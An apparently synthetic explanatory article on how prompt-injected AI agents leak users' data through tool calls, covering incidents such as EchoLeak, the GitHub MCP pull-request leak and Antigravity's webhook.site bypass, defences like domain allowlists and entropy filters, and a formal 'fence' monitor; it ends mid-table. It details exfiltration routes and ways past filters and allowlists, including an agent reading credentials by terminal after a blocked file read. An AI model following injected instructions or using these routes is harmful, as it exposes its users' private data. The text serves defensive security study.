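# Data exfiltration through AI agents' tool calls: restricting outbound tools, allowing local writes, and the loss of provenance in stored notes

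## Agents, tool calls and untrusted text

An AI agent is a language model that runs inside a loop of ordinary software. The model outputs requests for actions, such as reading a mailbox or sending a message, and the software carries them out. In data exfiltration through tool calls, an outsider writes instructions into text the agent will read, and the agent follows them and sends its user's private information to the outsider. One defence stops the agent from sending data out once it has read text from an outsider, but still lets it do local work such as writing notes. How well this defence works depends partly on what later happens to the notes.

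Such text is already in circulation. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Not all such text comes from criminals. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data, a practice it had adopted to fight abuse of its services.

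### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent loop in a form that other researchers have since reused. The software first assembles a context, which is all the text the model will receive: the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request. The model then produces either a prose reply or a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the context and passes the whole context to the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final reply.

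A model requests a tool call by outputting a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model takes in and puts out) in a structure that software can recognise. The software, not the model, executes the call, and it can refuse to do so. A runtime monitor is trusted code that allows or denies each call before it is executed.

Costa and colleagues model a tool as a function with two inputs and two outputs:

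f : (state of the world, arguments) → (new state of the world, result)

Both outputs of a tool call matter for data theft. Data gets out through the change to the world, such as a sent email, and a stranger's text gets in through the result. A session is a stretch of work with a single context. The context only grows during the session, so an email that the agent reads at the first step is still there at the ninth, when the model makes a different call. The software empties the context before the next session begins, but notes saved to storage remain.

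### Why a model follows text it merely reads

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 for attacks that rely on this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. The name alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by giving the database the command and the user's input separately, so that it never treats the input as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a similar remedy in operating systems, which allow a region of memory to be written or executed but not both, so that malicious data can't run as code.

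In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model predicts the next token from the text so far, and that nothing in this operation distinguishes instructions from data.

Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each part of the context in tags that give its role, such as user or tool output, and they train models to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags determine which role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, a "probe", to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran the probe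 on a conversation placed entirely inside user tags. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning, at 85% on average, and as user text at only 2%, so style had more influence than the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the attack success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

There is also a theoretical argument. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate is

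P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It runs from 0, when they are distributed identically, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible detector still errs 5% of the time. For the raw input the overlap is certain, because the word "send" has the same vector in an instruction as in an email. For the deeper layers, where surrounding text has altered the representation, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove one. So the theorem is less conclusive than it may sound, and for those layers the measurements by Ye and colleagues carry more of the weight. The theorem also leaves out systems in which a mechanism outside the model authorises the tool calls.

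Attack success rates vary widely. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports 156 attack episodes on each of two small open-weights models. Qwen2.5-1.5B requested the attacker's tool call in 64% of episodes, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 84%. The strongest commercial models do far better. The Decoder reported that, on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It also reported that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

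A 2% attack success rate would be low enough for many purposes, but an attacker picks the wording and can send it to many people. If the Gray Swan rate carried over to real mailboxes, fifteen variants sent to each of 10,000 assistants would succeed against about 200 of them. Fixed tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Aljumaily and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others, who tailored their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had reported attack success rates near zero. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because that rate counts as failure in web security.

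### The confused deputy

A prompt-injected agent does damage with permissions that its user gave it for good reasons. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, after Hardy's paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the compiler's directory, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to alter that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

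Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, which it could not keep apart. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A user without permission for the billing file has no such token to give the compiler.

An email assistant can use the user's credentials to carry out a stranger's request. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the agent conflating its instruction channel (what the user asks) with its data channel (what its tools retrieve). David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because their confusion has no complete fix of the kind Hardy found. Designers should therefore assume the worst case, that an attacker can directly use every tool the agent has, and limit what those tools can do. David C recommends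 a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that even perfect separation of instructions from data would still leave a gap. Hostile data can end up in a tool's arguments even when the agent follows only its user's instructions. For example, an assistant asked to write to a supplier might take the address from a forged email and send the message there without obeying any injected instruction.

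### Boundaries, taint and labels

In this section's example, an assistant with six tools works for a user named Alice. The trust boundary separates the people and systems allowed to see Alice's data from all others. Alice, her mailbox, her notes and the software that runs the assistant are inside it. A source is anything from which data enters the assistant's context. A sink, or outbound tool, is a tool whose call, arguments or side effects someone outside the boundary can observe.

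| Tool | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | Returns Alice's new mail | Source; strangers can write to it |
| fetch_url | Requests a web page and returns its text | Source and sink |
| write_note | Saves text in Alice's own storage | Local write |
| read_note | Returns a saved note | Source; its trustworthiness depends on the note's origin |
| send_email | Sends a message from Alice's account | Sink |
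| post_webhook | Sends data to a web address that accepts messages from programs | Sink |

Calling fetch_url to read a page also discloses the requested address to whoever runs the server, as *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) notes in its account of what an attacker can observe. This surprises people because the call looks like it only reads data. Other outbound channels are even less obvious.

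Taint is a mark on data, or on a whole session, that untrusted content may have influenced it. Information-flow control, the branch of security that studies such marks, generalises them into two labels. The integrity label records whether data can be trusted to guide actions: T for trusted, U for untrusted. The confidentiality label records who may read the data, for instance {Alice}. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the software computes the label of the result by an operation called the join, written ⊔, which keeps the restrictions of both. For integrity,

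T ⊔ T = T,  T ⊔ U = U,  U ⊔ U = U

so a summary of nine trusted messages and one untrusted message is untrusted. For confidentiality the join is the intersection of the two sets of readers. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an office example. Alex's inbox holds sales figures from Priya, which Alex and Priya may read, and a question from Marco, which Alex and Marco may read. A reply that draws on both has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own initiative. There is no attacker in this story. The label catches an ordinary indiscretion.

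Ideally the software would trace which messages had influenced a given output. Costa and colleagues know of no precise way to do that through a language model, so in their basic design every output's label is the join of the labels of everything in the context. This is cautious but imprecise. A stranger's birthday greeting taints a session as much as an attack does, because U means only that untrusted text could have influenced the output. The scheme's advantage is that the software keeps the labels outside the model, where the text of an email can't upgrade them.

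Two rules then provide most of the protection. The integrity rule allows a consequential call only if its label is T. The confidentiality rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is among its permitted readers. Costa and colleagues observe that the confidentiality rule alone limits what prompt injection can achieve but does not stop it, since a stranger can still steer the agent.

### Three conditions for theft

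An attacker can steal data through an AI agent only if the agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". The untrusted content can carry the attacker's instructions, and outside communication lets the agent send out the private data.

The conditions apply to the agent as a whole, so tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that met all three conditions by itself. Anyone could post an issue in a public project, and the agent could read its user's private projects and publish what it found there. Willison (2026) describes a case closer to Alice's. A user asked Superhuman AI, an email assistant, to summarise recent mail, and one untrusted message caused it to submit the content of dozens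 of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker-controlled form. The company issued a fix.

In Willison's view, the only reliable prevention is to remove one of the three, and the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. It is hard to see an alternative for an email assistant, because its job is to read private mail, much of it from strangers.

### An undefended run

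Alice asks her assistant to summarise the day's mail and save the summary as a note. The context holds her request, the developer's instructions and her account number, which the software has loaded from her profile. The context's label is (T, {Alice}). No monitor checks the assistant's tool calls.

1. **read_inbox.** The model requests the new mail and the software fetches three messages. Two come from colleagues. The third, from a stranger, asks the assistant to email Alice's account number to an address in the message. All three enter the context, whose label becomes (U, {Alice}): private data and untrusted content are now together.
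2. **send_email.** The software passes the longer context back to the model, which requests an email to the stranger's address with the account number in the body. The tool exists and the arguments are well formed, so the software sends the message from Alice's account. The number has crossed the trust boundary. Either of the two label rules would have blocked this call.
3. **write_note.** The model requests a note containing a summary of the mail, and the software saves it.
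4. **Final reply.** The model tells Alice that the summary is ready. She has the note she asked for and, unless she looks in her sent mail, no sign that anything else happened.

The stranger could not watch any of this. In the threat model of Piet and colleagues, the attacker's only feedback is the stolen data, when it arrives.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a case much like this run, in which the account number leaves inside a web address, and gives a precise test for whether such an event is a leak. The test compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent leaks if an injection lets the attacker distinguish between possible values of the user's data that the attacker could not have distinguished by sending any message to the reference agent. If Alice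 had authorised her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injected demand for the calendar would not count as a leak, because the stranger could have got it by requesting a meeting. The assistant would still have done something Alice did not authorise. An injected demand for a password reset code would count as a leak, because the reference agent never sends one. Alice's request to summarise her mail requires no outgoing message, so the reference agent would have told the stranger nothing, whatever the email said.

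## Which tool calls carry data out

Alice's account number was sent out through send_email, which is plainly an outbound tool. Other outbound tools are harder to recognise, and a designer who sorts tools by name, or by whether they read or write, will misclassify some of them. Withdrawing outbound tools protects Alice only if the designer has identified all of them.

A tool call can leak private data through anything an outsider can observe about it, if the data influences what they observe. An email's recipient sees the call's arguments, while other outsiders may see only that a call happened, when it happened, or a side effect it caused elsewhere. In Dongol's formal model, the designer lists the tools the attacker can observe, and the proofs assume that list is complete. If the designer omits one, the proofs remain valid, but the agent can still leak data through that tool.

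Even an email from a user to themselves can carry data out. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could contain images held on outside servers. When the user opened a message, the mail program requested the image from an address the attacker had chosen. That address could include a OneDrive link that let anyone who had it download a file without logging in.

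Replies and comments can carry data out, just as email can. In June 2025 researchers at Cato Networks filed a malicious support ticket with a company that used Atlassian's agent tools. When an employee asked the agent to handle the ticket, the agent could copy internal data into it, where the outsider who had filed the ticket could read it. Webhooks are an even simpler way to send data out, because whoever set up the receiving address can read whatever arrives there.

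### Reads that send

Alice's fetch_url tool is outbound because a server's owner sees the address of every page the tool requests from that server. The address can contain any text after the domain name, including her account number, so a request can carry data out even if the page that comes back is blank.

Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* shows how a tool whose stated purpose is to read web pages can carry data out of Antigravity, Google's programming environment. The agent read a file of passwords and keys with one tool, then passed the contents to the web-reading tool. Neither call required human approval. The post therefore warns against automatically approving read-only tools.

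In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, a developer can mark a tool as read-only and, separately, as "open-world", meaning that it reaches outside systems. Under Microsoft's suggested policy, a read-only tool may always run if it stays inside a closed system, but if it is open-world, it may run only when all its arguments are public.

Some developers instead restrict which addresses the model can fetch. Anthropic's Claude app could fetch only addresses that the user had typed, that its own search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched, so the model could not compose an address containing private data. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had exploited the linked pages with a site that offered a link for each letter of the alphabet, and further links under each. The site contained instructions for the model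 to find the user's profile letter by letter. The server logged the pages the model opened, and their order spelled out the answer. Each choice among 26 links conveys log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic removed the ability to follow such links.

Typing into a web page can also send data out. OpenAI's browser agent Operator usually asked the user for confirmation before submitting a form. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger led it to a page that transmitted the contents of a text box as they were typed. When Operator typed a private email address into the box, the page sent it before there was any form submission to confirm.

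A search query is egress because it goes to the company that runs the search engine, which is outside Alice's trust boundary. A stranger who sent her an email can't normally see the query. The danger is greater if the attacker operates the search tool. Dongol's proofs exclude this case because the attacker could read each query and use what the agent had already revealed to choose a reply that steers it.

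### EchoLeak: data in an image address

The EchoLeak data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot needed no outbound tool call. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions about a company's mail and documents. It searches them for passages relevant to the user's question and adds those passages to the model's context.

The attacker sent an employee one email. Its instructions were written as if for the human reader and did not mention AI, so Microsoft's prompt injection classifier let them through. The email also had passages on everyday subjects such as staff leave, so an ordinary question was likely to retrieve it. When one did, the model followed the instructions and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included the most sensitive information from the model's context.

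Two further safeguards should have stopped the image from loading. Copilot removed links and images that pointed to outside servers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them in Markdown, the formatting notation chat programs use. The user's browser could load images only from a list of approved domains, but the list included Microsoft Teams, and a Teams address would forward a request to any server named in the address. The browser requested the image from Teams, which forwarded the request, with the data in it, to the attacker.

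Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* emphasises that the attacker needed no login and the victim did not have to click anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the security group Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft completed its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The Hans India's *AI Security Alarm* reports that Microsoft applied the patch on its own servers and said the flaw had affected no customers.

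A monitor that checks only tool calls would have missed this attack, because the data was in the model's final reply and the browser made the request. The reply would not have looked unusual either. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) models the attack and finds a breach of confidentiality without a breach of integrity, since Copilot puts images in its answers even without an attack. Displaying an answer therefore has to count as an outbound action unless the display program is blocked from loading content from other servers.

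### GitHub: private files in a public pull request

GitHub's MCP server, the connector Willison used to illustrate the lethal trifecta, gives an agent access to all the public and private repositories (code projects) that its user can open. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrates the attack.

The researchers posted an issue, a kind of public bug report, in a demonstration account's public repository, asking for more information about the project's author. They had Claude 4 Opus look through the open issues, as any maintainer might. The model read the issue, opened the account's private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository, where anyone could read the names of the private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

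Every tool here worked as its developers intended. The call that leaked the data made an ordinary contribution to a project, and it was outbound only because the project was public. Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone, because the danger comes from the order in which an agent uses tools that are not themselves flawed. It proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule blocks the attack, but it also blocks any legitimate task that involves two repositories.

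In August 2025, GitHub took a narrower first measure and began scanning tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This protects credentials, which have recognisable formats. It would probably have let through the demonstration's data, such as a salary and a plan to emigrate, because such details have no recognisable format.

In 2026 Microsoft and GitHub added labels to the server's results. The labels mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. An agent's software can then block public posts once the agent's context holds both untrusted and private material. Users have to turn the labels on. Support in GitHub's own command-line agent is experimental and doesn't yet cover every tool.

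### Antigravity: a logging site on the default list

Antigravity had a list of domains that its browser could visit, but in November 2025 an attack got through despite the list. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a developer who asks the agent for help with accounting software and gives it an online guide. The guide has instructions partway down, in one-point type, to gather code and credentials for a tool that does not exist.

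Antigravity's file reader blocked access to the credentials file because the developer had marked it to be kept out of shared code. The model instead printed the file with a terminal command, encoded the contents into a webhook.site address, and told a second agent, which controlled the browser, to open that address. Webhook.site is a legitimate service that gives anyone an address and a log of the requests to it. It was on Antigravity's default list of allowed sites, so the browser opened the page and the credentials appeared in the attacker's log.

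Google responded mostly by disclosing the risk. It warned new users about data exfiltration and publicly listed the problem among known issues that it was working to fix. PromptArmor did not report its finding privately because Google already knew of the risk. None of the published accounts gives a date for webhook.site's removal from the default list. According to an unofficial copy of Google's *Allowlist / Denylist*, the default list is optional and the browser asks before it opens an unlisted site. The list is a text file on the user's computer, so a local write could in principle add sites to it. Google blocks outside domains for agents built in AI Studio, another of its products, until the developer declares them.

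Besides the browser, data could leave through image requests. Odson and Morris (June 2026) showed in *Faking the Pipeline* that Antigravity would still load an image from an attacker's server with a key in the image's address. The agent asked for approval first, and the user gave it, but the request described the action as generating a "visual debug token" and showed neither the command nor the destination.

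### Splitting a secret across requests

These cases show that leaks are possible, but not how often they succeed or which checks stop them. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) set up a test at eBay to measure both. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B and automatically fetched a preview of any web address in the user's message, which was always a request to summarise a page. The agent's context also held a secret, and the page contained instructions to send the secret to a server that recorded every request.

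Lan and colleagues put the instructions in one of four places on a web page: its title, its hidden description, its body or the text of its links. The agent reached the page either directly or through an address that redirected to it. The instructions asked the agent to send the secret either in a single request or in four pieces. Lan and colleagues ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. Data reached the server in 423 of them, or 88%. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

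In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply to the user gave no sign of the leak, which is why Lan and colleagues call the leak silent. A safety check that reads only replies would have missed nearly all of these attacks. The rates call for some caution because the model was weak, the secret was in plain view, and the agent had almost no safety instructions.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to notice. When the model sent everything at once, some data reached the server in 99% of runs, on average. When it sent four pieces, that fell to 77%. A run counts if even one request arrives, so the attacker must have received the whole secret less often than that. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognisably sensitive data (Leak@1) fell from 96.7% to 26.3%.

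Failed attacks explain only part of this drop. Among the split runs in which something got out, the first request registered as sensitive only about a third of the time (0.263 / 0.771). However, the paper's value for the first three requests (0.158) is lower than its value for the first request alone, which is impossible by the paper's own definition because the first three include the first. This makes the exact size of the effect doubtful, though its direction is believable.

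A content filter inspects what a request contains, so splitting works directly against it. One filter in the study measured Shannon entropy, which is high for the random-looking strings used as keys:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are the i-th distinct character. The filter blocked any value longer than ten characters with H above 4.0. A string of n characters has an entropy of at most log₂ n bits, so only strings of at least 17 characters can exceed that threshold. A four-character piece of a key has at most 2 bits. The paper's 20-character sample key has about 3.85 bits, so it would pass the filter even without being split.

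### Checking the destination instead

Lan and colleagues compared defences on one version of the attack, in which the agent fetched the page directly and sent the secret in one request. Each row of this table covers 30 runs.

| Defence | Model attempted to send | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the developer's instructions | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
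| Warning and tags together | 57% | 57% |
| List of allowed domains | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |

The defences that rely on the model's cooperation did badly. All the others, including the content filters, let nothing out, so the final column isn't evidence that domain lists work better than filters. The number of attempts each defence faced is more informative. The domain list faced 30 and blocked them all, while the keyword filter faced seven. The entropy filter faced none, so its result isn't evidence that it works. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values while the entropy filter was active, but it is hard to see how the model could have known the filter was there, since it never blocked anything.

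The better argument for a domain list is that it blocks requests by destination, without looking at their contents. All four pieces of a split secret go to the same server, so the software can refuse every one. Lan and colleagues did not run the split attack against any defence, so this remains a prediction, though a safe one for a server that is clearly off the list, which is the kind they chose for the attacker.

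The result for "redirect detection" provides little evidence about redirects, because the defence runs involved none. The rule also didn't check for them. It blocked numeric server addresses, certain domain endings and addresses containing words such as "collect", which appears in the paper's own example of an attack address. An attacker could pick another word. A true redirect check would compare every forwarding step with the domain list. This would stop an allowed address from sending the browser to an unlisted one, but it would miss onward requests that the allowed server makes itself.

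A list of permitted domains fails to prevent exfiltration when an outsider can receive data at one of them. Webhook.site is designed to let anyone do this, but most of the domains that cause the problem are reputable. In the attack on Superhuman AI, the permitted domain was docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form can record data included in the URL used to open it. Salesforce's agent product permitted a domain whose registration had lapsed. Security researchers bought the domain in 2025 and received customer data there.

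Data can be stolen through an allowed domain, as Willison's January 2026 account of Claude Cowork shows. Anthropic limited the agent's web traffic to a short list of domains that included Anthropic's own service. Researchers at PromptArmor wrote an injection that supplied an access key to their own Anthropic account. The agent then uploaded the user's files to that account, and the list allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic. To stop this, a monitor has to check which account receives the data as well as which domain.

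PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to common allowlist entries. Anyone can publish a package on npm, the main library of JavaScript code, so an agent with access to npm could publish Alice's data there. A wildcard such as `*.amazonaws.com` covers every customer of Amazon's cloud, including an attacker who rents storage there. PromptArmor recommends listing the exact address that a task needs. Allowing only requests that retrieve pages is not enough, since the Google Forms leak used that kind of request.

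A list of allowed domains is still useful because it forces the attacker to find a listed service that accepts strangers' data. But a long default list makes that search easy. When OpenAI gave its Codex programming agent internet access in June 2025, the default list for users who turned access on had 71 domains.

### Hard cases

Adding an event to Alice's private calendar is a local write. But if the agent invites a guest from outside, the calendar service sends that guest the title and description, so the call carries data out just as an email would. On a public calendar, every event is outbound, even one without guests.

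Saving a file to a shared folder is outbound if anyone outside the boundary can open the folder. The call doesn't show who has access, so the monitor has to look up the folder's current members, as Microsoft's prototype does for chat channels before it allows a message. The agent can also expose the file later by creating a link that opens it without a login, because anyone who obtains the link can read the file.

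Programmers record changes on their own machine with git commit and copy them to another machine with **git push**. The files stay inside the boundary if the push goes to a server that the company runs for its own staff, but a push to a public repository publishes them. The model can supply the destination as an argument, so a monitor that approves "git push" by name allows both. Restricting pushes to github.com doesn't prevent exfiltration either, because an attacker can have a repository there too.

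A DNS lookup can carry data out even when a firewall blocks the connection that follows. Before a program connects to a named server, it looks up the server's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS), and the query goes to a name server run by the domain's owner. If the agent looks up a name that begins with Alice's account number and ends with the attacker's domain, the attacker receives the number. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) cites a July 2026 report of an indirect prompt injection that sent data out through DNS from the macOS Terminal. A domain list therefore has to cover lookups as well as connections. Lan and colleagues did not test this channel.

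Blocking a tool call can itself disclose information. Dongol gives the example of an injection that calls an internal tool Alice may or may not have enabled. Nobody outside can see the tool run, but if the refusal appears in an error message or a log that the attacker can read, the attacker learns whether Alice has enabled the tool.

In Dongol's second example, an attacker learns one bit of a secret even though the domain list works perfectly. The list permits a single newsletter page. The injected instructions tell the agent to fetch the newsletter if a secret value is 0, and otherwise to fetch a page on the attacker's server. The monitor allows the first request and blocks the second. An attacker who can see whether the newsletter request went out then knows whether the secret is 0, although no request contained it. If the attacker could repeat this for each bit, extracting a 128-bit key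 would be slow, taking 128 rounds, but a filter that checks the content of the requests would find nothing.

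## Withdrawing outbound tools after an untrusted read

Once a designer has listed Alice's outbound tools, the monitor can withdraw them using only a few rules, without having to recognise malicious messages. Dongol calls this withdrawal a fence. The first section's test for a leak comes from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026), which also proves what a fence guarantees.

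### The capability monitor

The designer chooses two sets of tools in advance. C₀ holds the tools the assistant has when a session begins, and R holds the tools to withdraw. The monitor keeps a third set, C, of the tools the assistant may use at the moment. It follows three rules:

1. **New session.** Once the context is empty, set C to C₀. No other event adds a tool to C.
2. **Request for a tool t.** Allow the call if t ∈ C and deny it otherwise. Leave C unchanged either way.
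3. **Untrusted read.** When the assistant reads from a source that strangers can write to, replace C with C \ R (C without the members of R) before the model takes another step.

Dongol calls software that works this way a capability monitor. For Alice, C₀ contains all six tools and R = {fetch_url, send_email, post_webhook}. The run from the first section now goes differently:

| Request | Decision | C afterwards |
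|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | Allowed | read_inbox, write_note, read_note |
| send_email, with the account number | Denied | Unchanged |
| write_note, with the summary | Allowed | Unchanged |

The model still follows the stranger's instruction and tries to send the email, but the monitor blocks it. Alice gets her summary. The monitor would also have blocked a web request or a webhook, so the stranger gains nothing by asking for a different outbound tool.

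The monitor judges each read by the name of its source, without looking at the content. Strangers can write to the inbox, so the assistant loses its outbound tools after reading it, even on a day when only colleagues have written. In the first section's terms, the monitor applies Costa and colleagues' integrity rule with a single label for the whole context, and only to the tools in R.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a similar design as part of a defence against attacks that spread from agent to agent through files. When the agent reads external content, the software marks the model's state as contaminated. The agent can still summarise, classify and analyse, but the software denies high-risk actions or asks for approval. It also marks any file the agent then writes as derived from tainted content, and the model can't remove the mark. Dongol's monitor has no such mark. The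 model wrote the note in the table's last row just after reading the stranger's message, and none of the three rules records this.

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

Dongol's proof uses the reference agent from the first section, which never obeys untrusted text. The reference and real agents run under the same monitor and follow the same plan, a list of steps. A trusted planner fixes these steps from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. For Alice, the plan is to load her profile, read the inbox, summarise the mail and save the note. The model does the work within a step, such as writing the summary. The real agent differs from the reference only in that, after reading untrusted text, it may interrupt the plan to make a call requested in that text.

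Each run r of an agent has three records. Sec(r) is the user's private data, Act(r) is the untrusted text the attacker supplied, and Obs(r) is the list of calls the attacker saw, with their arguments. Two runs r₁ and r₂ form a leak if

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

The attacker sent the same text both times and saw different results, so the difference must have come from the private data. An agent is relatively secure if, for every leak, the reference agent also has two runs that form a leak between the same secrets. The reference runs must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the real ones, but can use different attacker text.

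That freedom is why the calendar example in the first section doesn't count as a leak, but it also allows some cases that look like plain theft. Suppose Alice's plan is to tell a stranger whether a guess at her PIN is right, and an injection makes the assistant send the PIN itself. This is secure under the definition, because the stranger could have distinguished any two PINs by guessing one of them. Dongol therefore adds a stricter, "uniform" version, in which the text given to the reference agent may depend on the attacker's text but not on the secrets. The fence satisfies this version, but the PIN example doesn't.

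### The fence theorem

Dongol makes worst-case assumptions about the model by letting the attacker choose a parser and an oracle. The parser determines what text the model treats as an instruction and which tool call it then makes, and the oracle determines when the model obeys. The call's arguments may include anything in the agent's memory.

Let I be the set of tools that injected text can make the model call. The theorem has two conditions:

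- I ⊆ R, so the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can use.
- No trusted input, such as a message from the user, returns a tool in R to C.

If both hold, the agent is relatively secure for every plan, every oracle and every parser that calls only tools in I. A monitor that refused every call would also satisfy the theorem, so satisfying it does not guarantee that the agent remains useful.

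Alice's guarantee is stronger than the definition alone suggests. Her plan makes no call that outsiders can see, so the reference agent shows the stranger nothing. Dongol proves that limits on what the reference agent discloses also apply to any relatively secure agent, so nothing the stranger sees can depend on Alice's data.

The proof runs the two agents side by side and relies on one fact that stays true throughout:

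untrusted text in the context ⇒ C ∩ R = ∅

At the start the context contains no untrusted text, so the statement holds. Untrusted text can enter only through a read that the monitor allows, and the monitor removes R from C in the same step. The tools in R then stay out of C while the text remains in the context.

If the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor denies it. Such calls occur only when there is untrusted text in the context, and the tool is then no longer in C. The attacker sees nothing, C does not change, and the reference agent waits. Every other step is part of the plan, so both agents take it, and both get the same answer because their monitors hold the same C. Every run of the real agent therefore has a matching reference run with the same secrets, untrusted text and observations, so any leak in the real agent is also a leak in the reference.

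Dongol wrote the proofs with help from Anthropic's Claude Code, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them. The remaining doubts are about how closely the formal model resembles agents in use.

### Limits of the guarantee

The largest difference is that the agent loop from the first section has no fixed plan. The model chooses each call after seeing the result of the last one. Dongol excludes such agents because a reference agent would have no plan to follow. The monitor still works on them. If R contains every outbound tool, the agent can't make an outbound call after the untrusted read, regardless of the model's output. But without a plan, the theorem can't distinguish the disclosures that Alice's task required from those that an injection added.

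The theorem also treats an obeyed instruction as a single call whose result the agent does not store. Real injections often have several steps. In the Antigravity attack, the agent printed a file, encoded it and opened a web address. Dongol proves a second theorem for injected programs of any length. This theorem requires the software to discard whatever the program writes to the agent's memory, since a write that persists could change data the plan later sends. It also requires the fence to cover reads. In a case called Conditional Fetch, an injected program opens one of two pages on the attacker's server, depending on a secret. The program makes no call that counts as sending, but the server's owner sees which page it opened.

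Another restriction is that the oracle is a schedule fixed in advance. The model may obey at its second step or its tenth, but the timing can't depend on the private data or the monitor's refusals. Real models receive refusals and often try again. Retrying alone can't defeat the fence, because the monitor denies every attempt. The restriction matters more if the agent can still make a call that outsiders can see, since the model could then signal a secret through the timing of that call.

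The basic theorem assumes an attacker who sees the contents and order of calls but not their timing. It compares two runs only if the same number of calls reaches the attacker between one read and the next. The conditional newsletter request at the end of the previous section therefore doesn't count as a leak under the theorem, although a real attacker could learn from it. Dongol has a version for attackers who can time each step, which applies when private data doesn't affect which steps the plan takes. Alice's plan meets this condition because its steps are always the same.

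Dongol also gives a formal version of Willison's point about combinations of tools. An agent that summarises an email while holding a secret is secure if it can only read the inbox or only fetch web pages, but it leaks the secret if it can do both.

### Where the fence has to go

In some designs the plan raises the fence itself, by calling a tool named Lock that makes the monitor refuse further sends. The plan's author then has to decide where to put the call. Dongol compares three versions of an agent that reads a stranger's email:

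| Version | Order of steps | What an injected email could carry |
|---|---|---|
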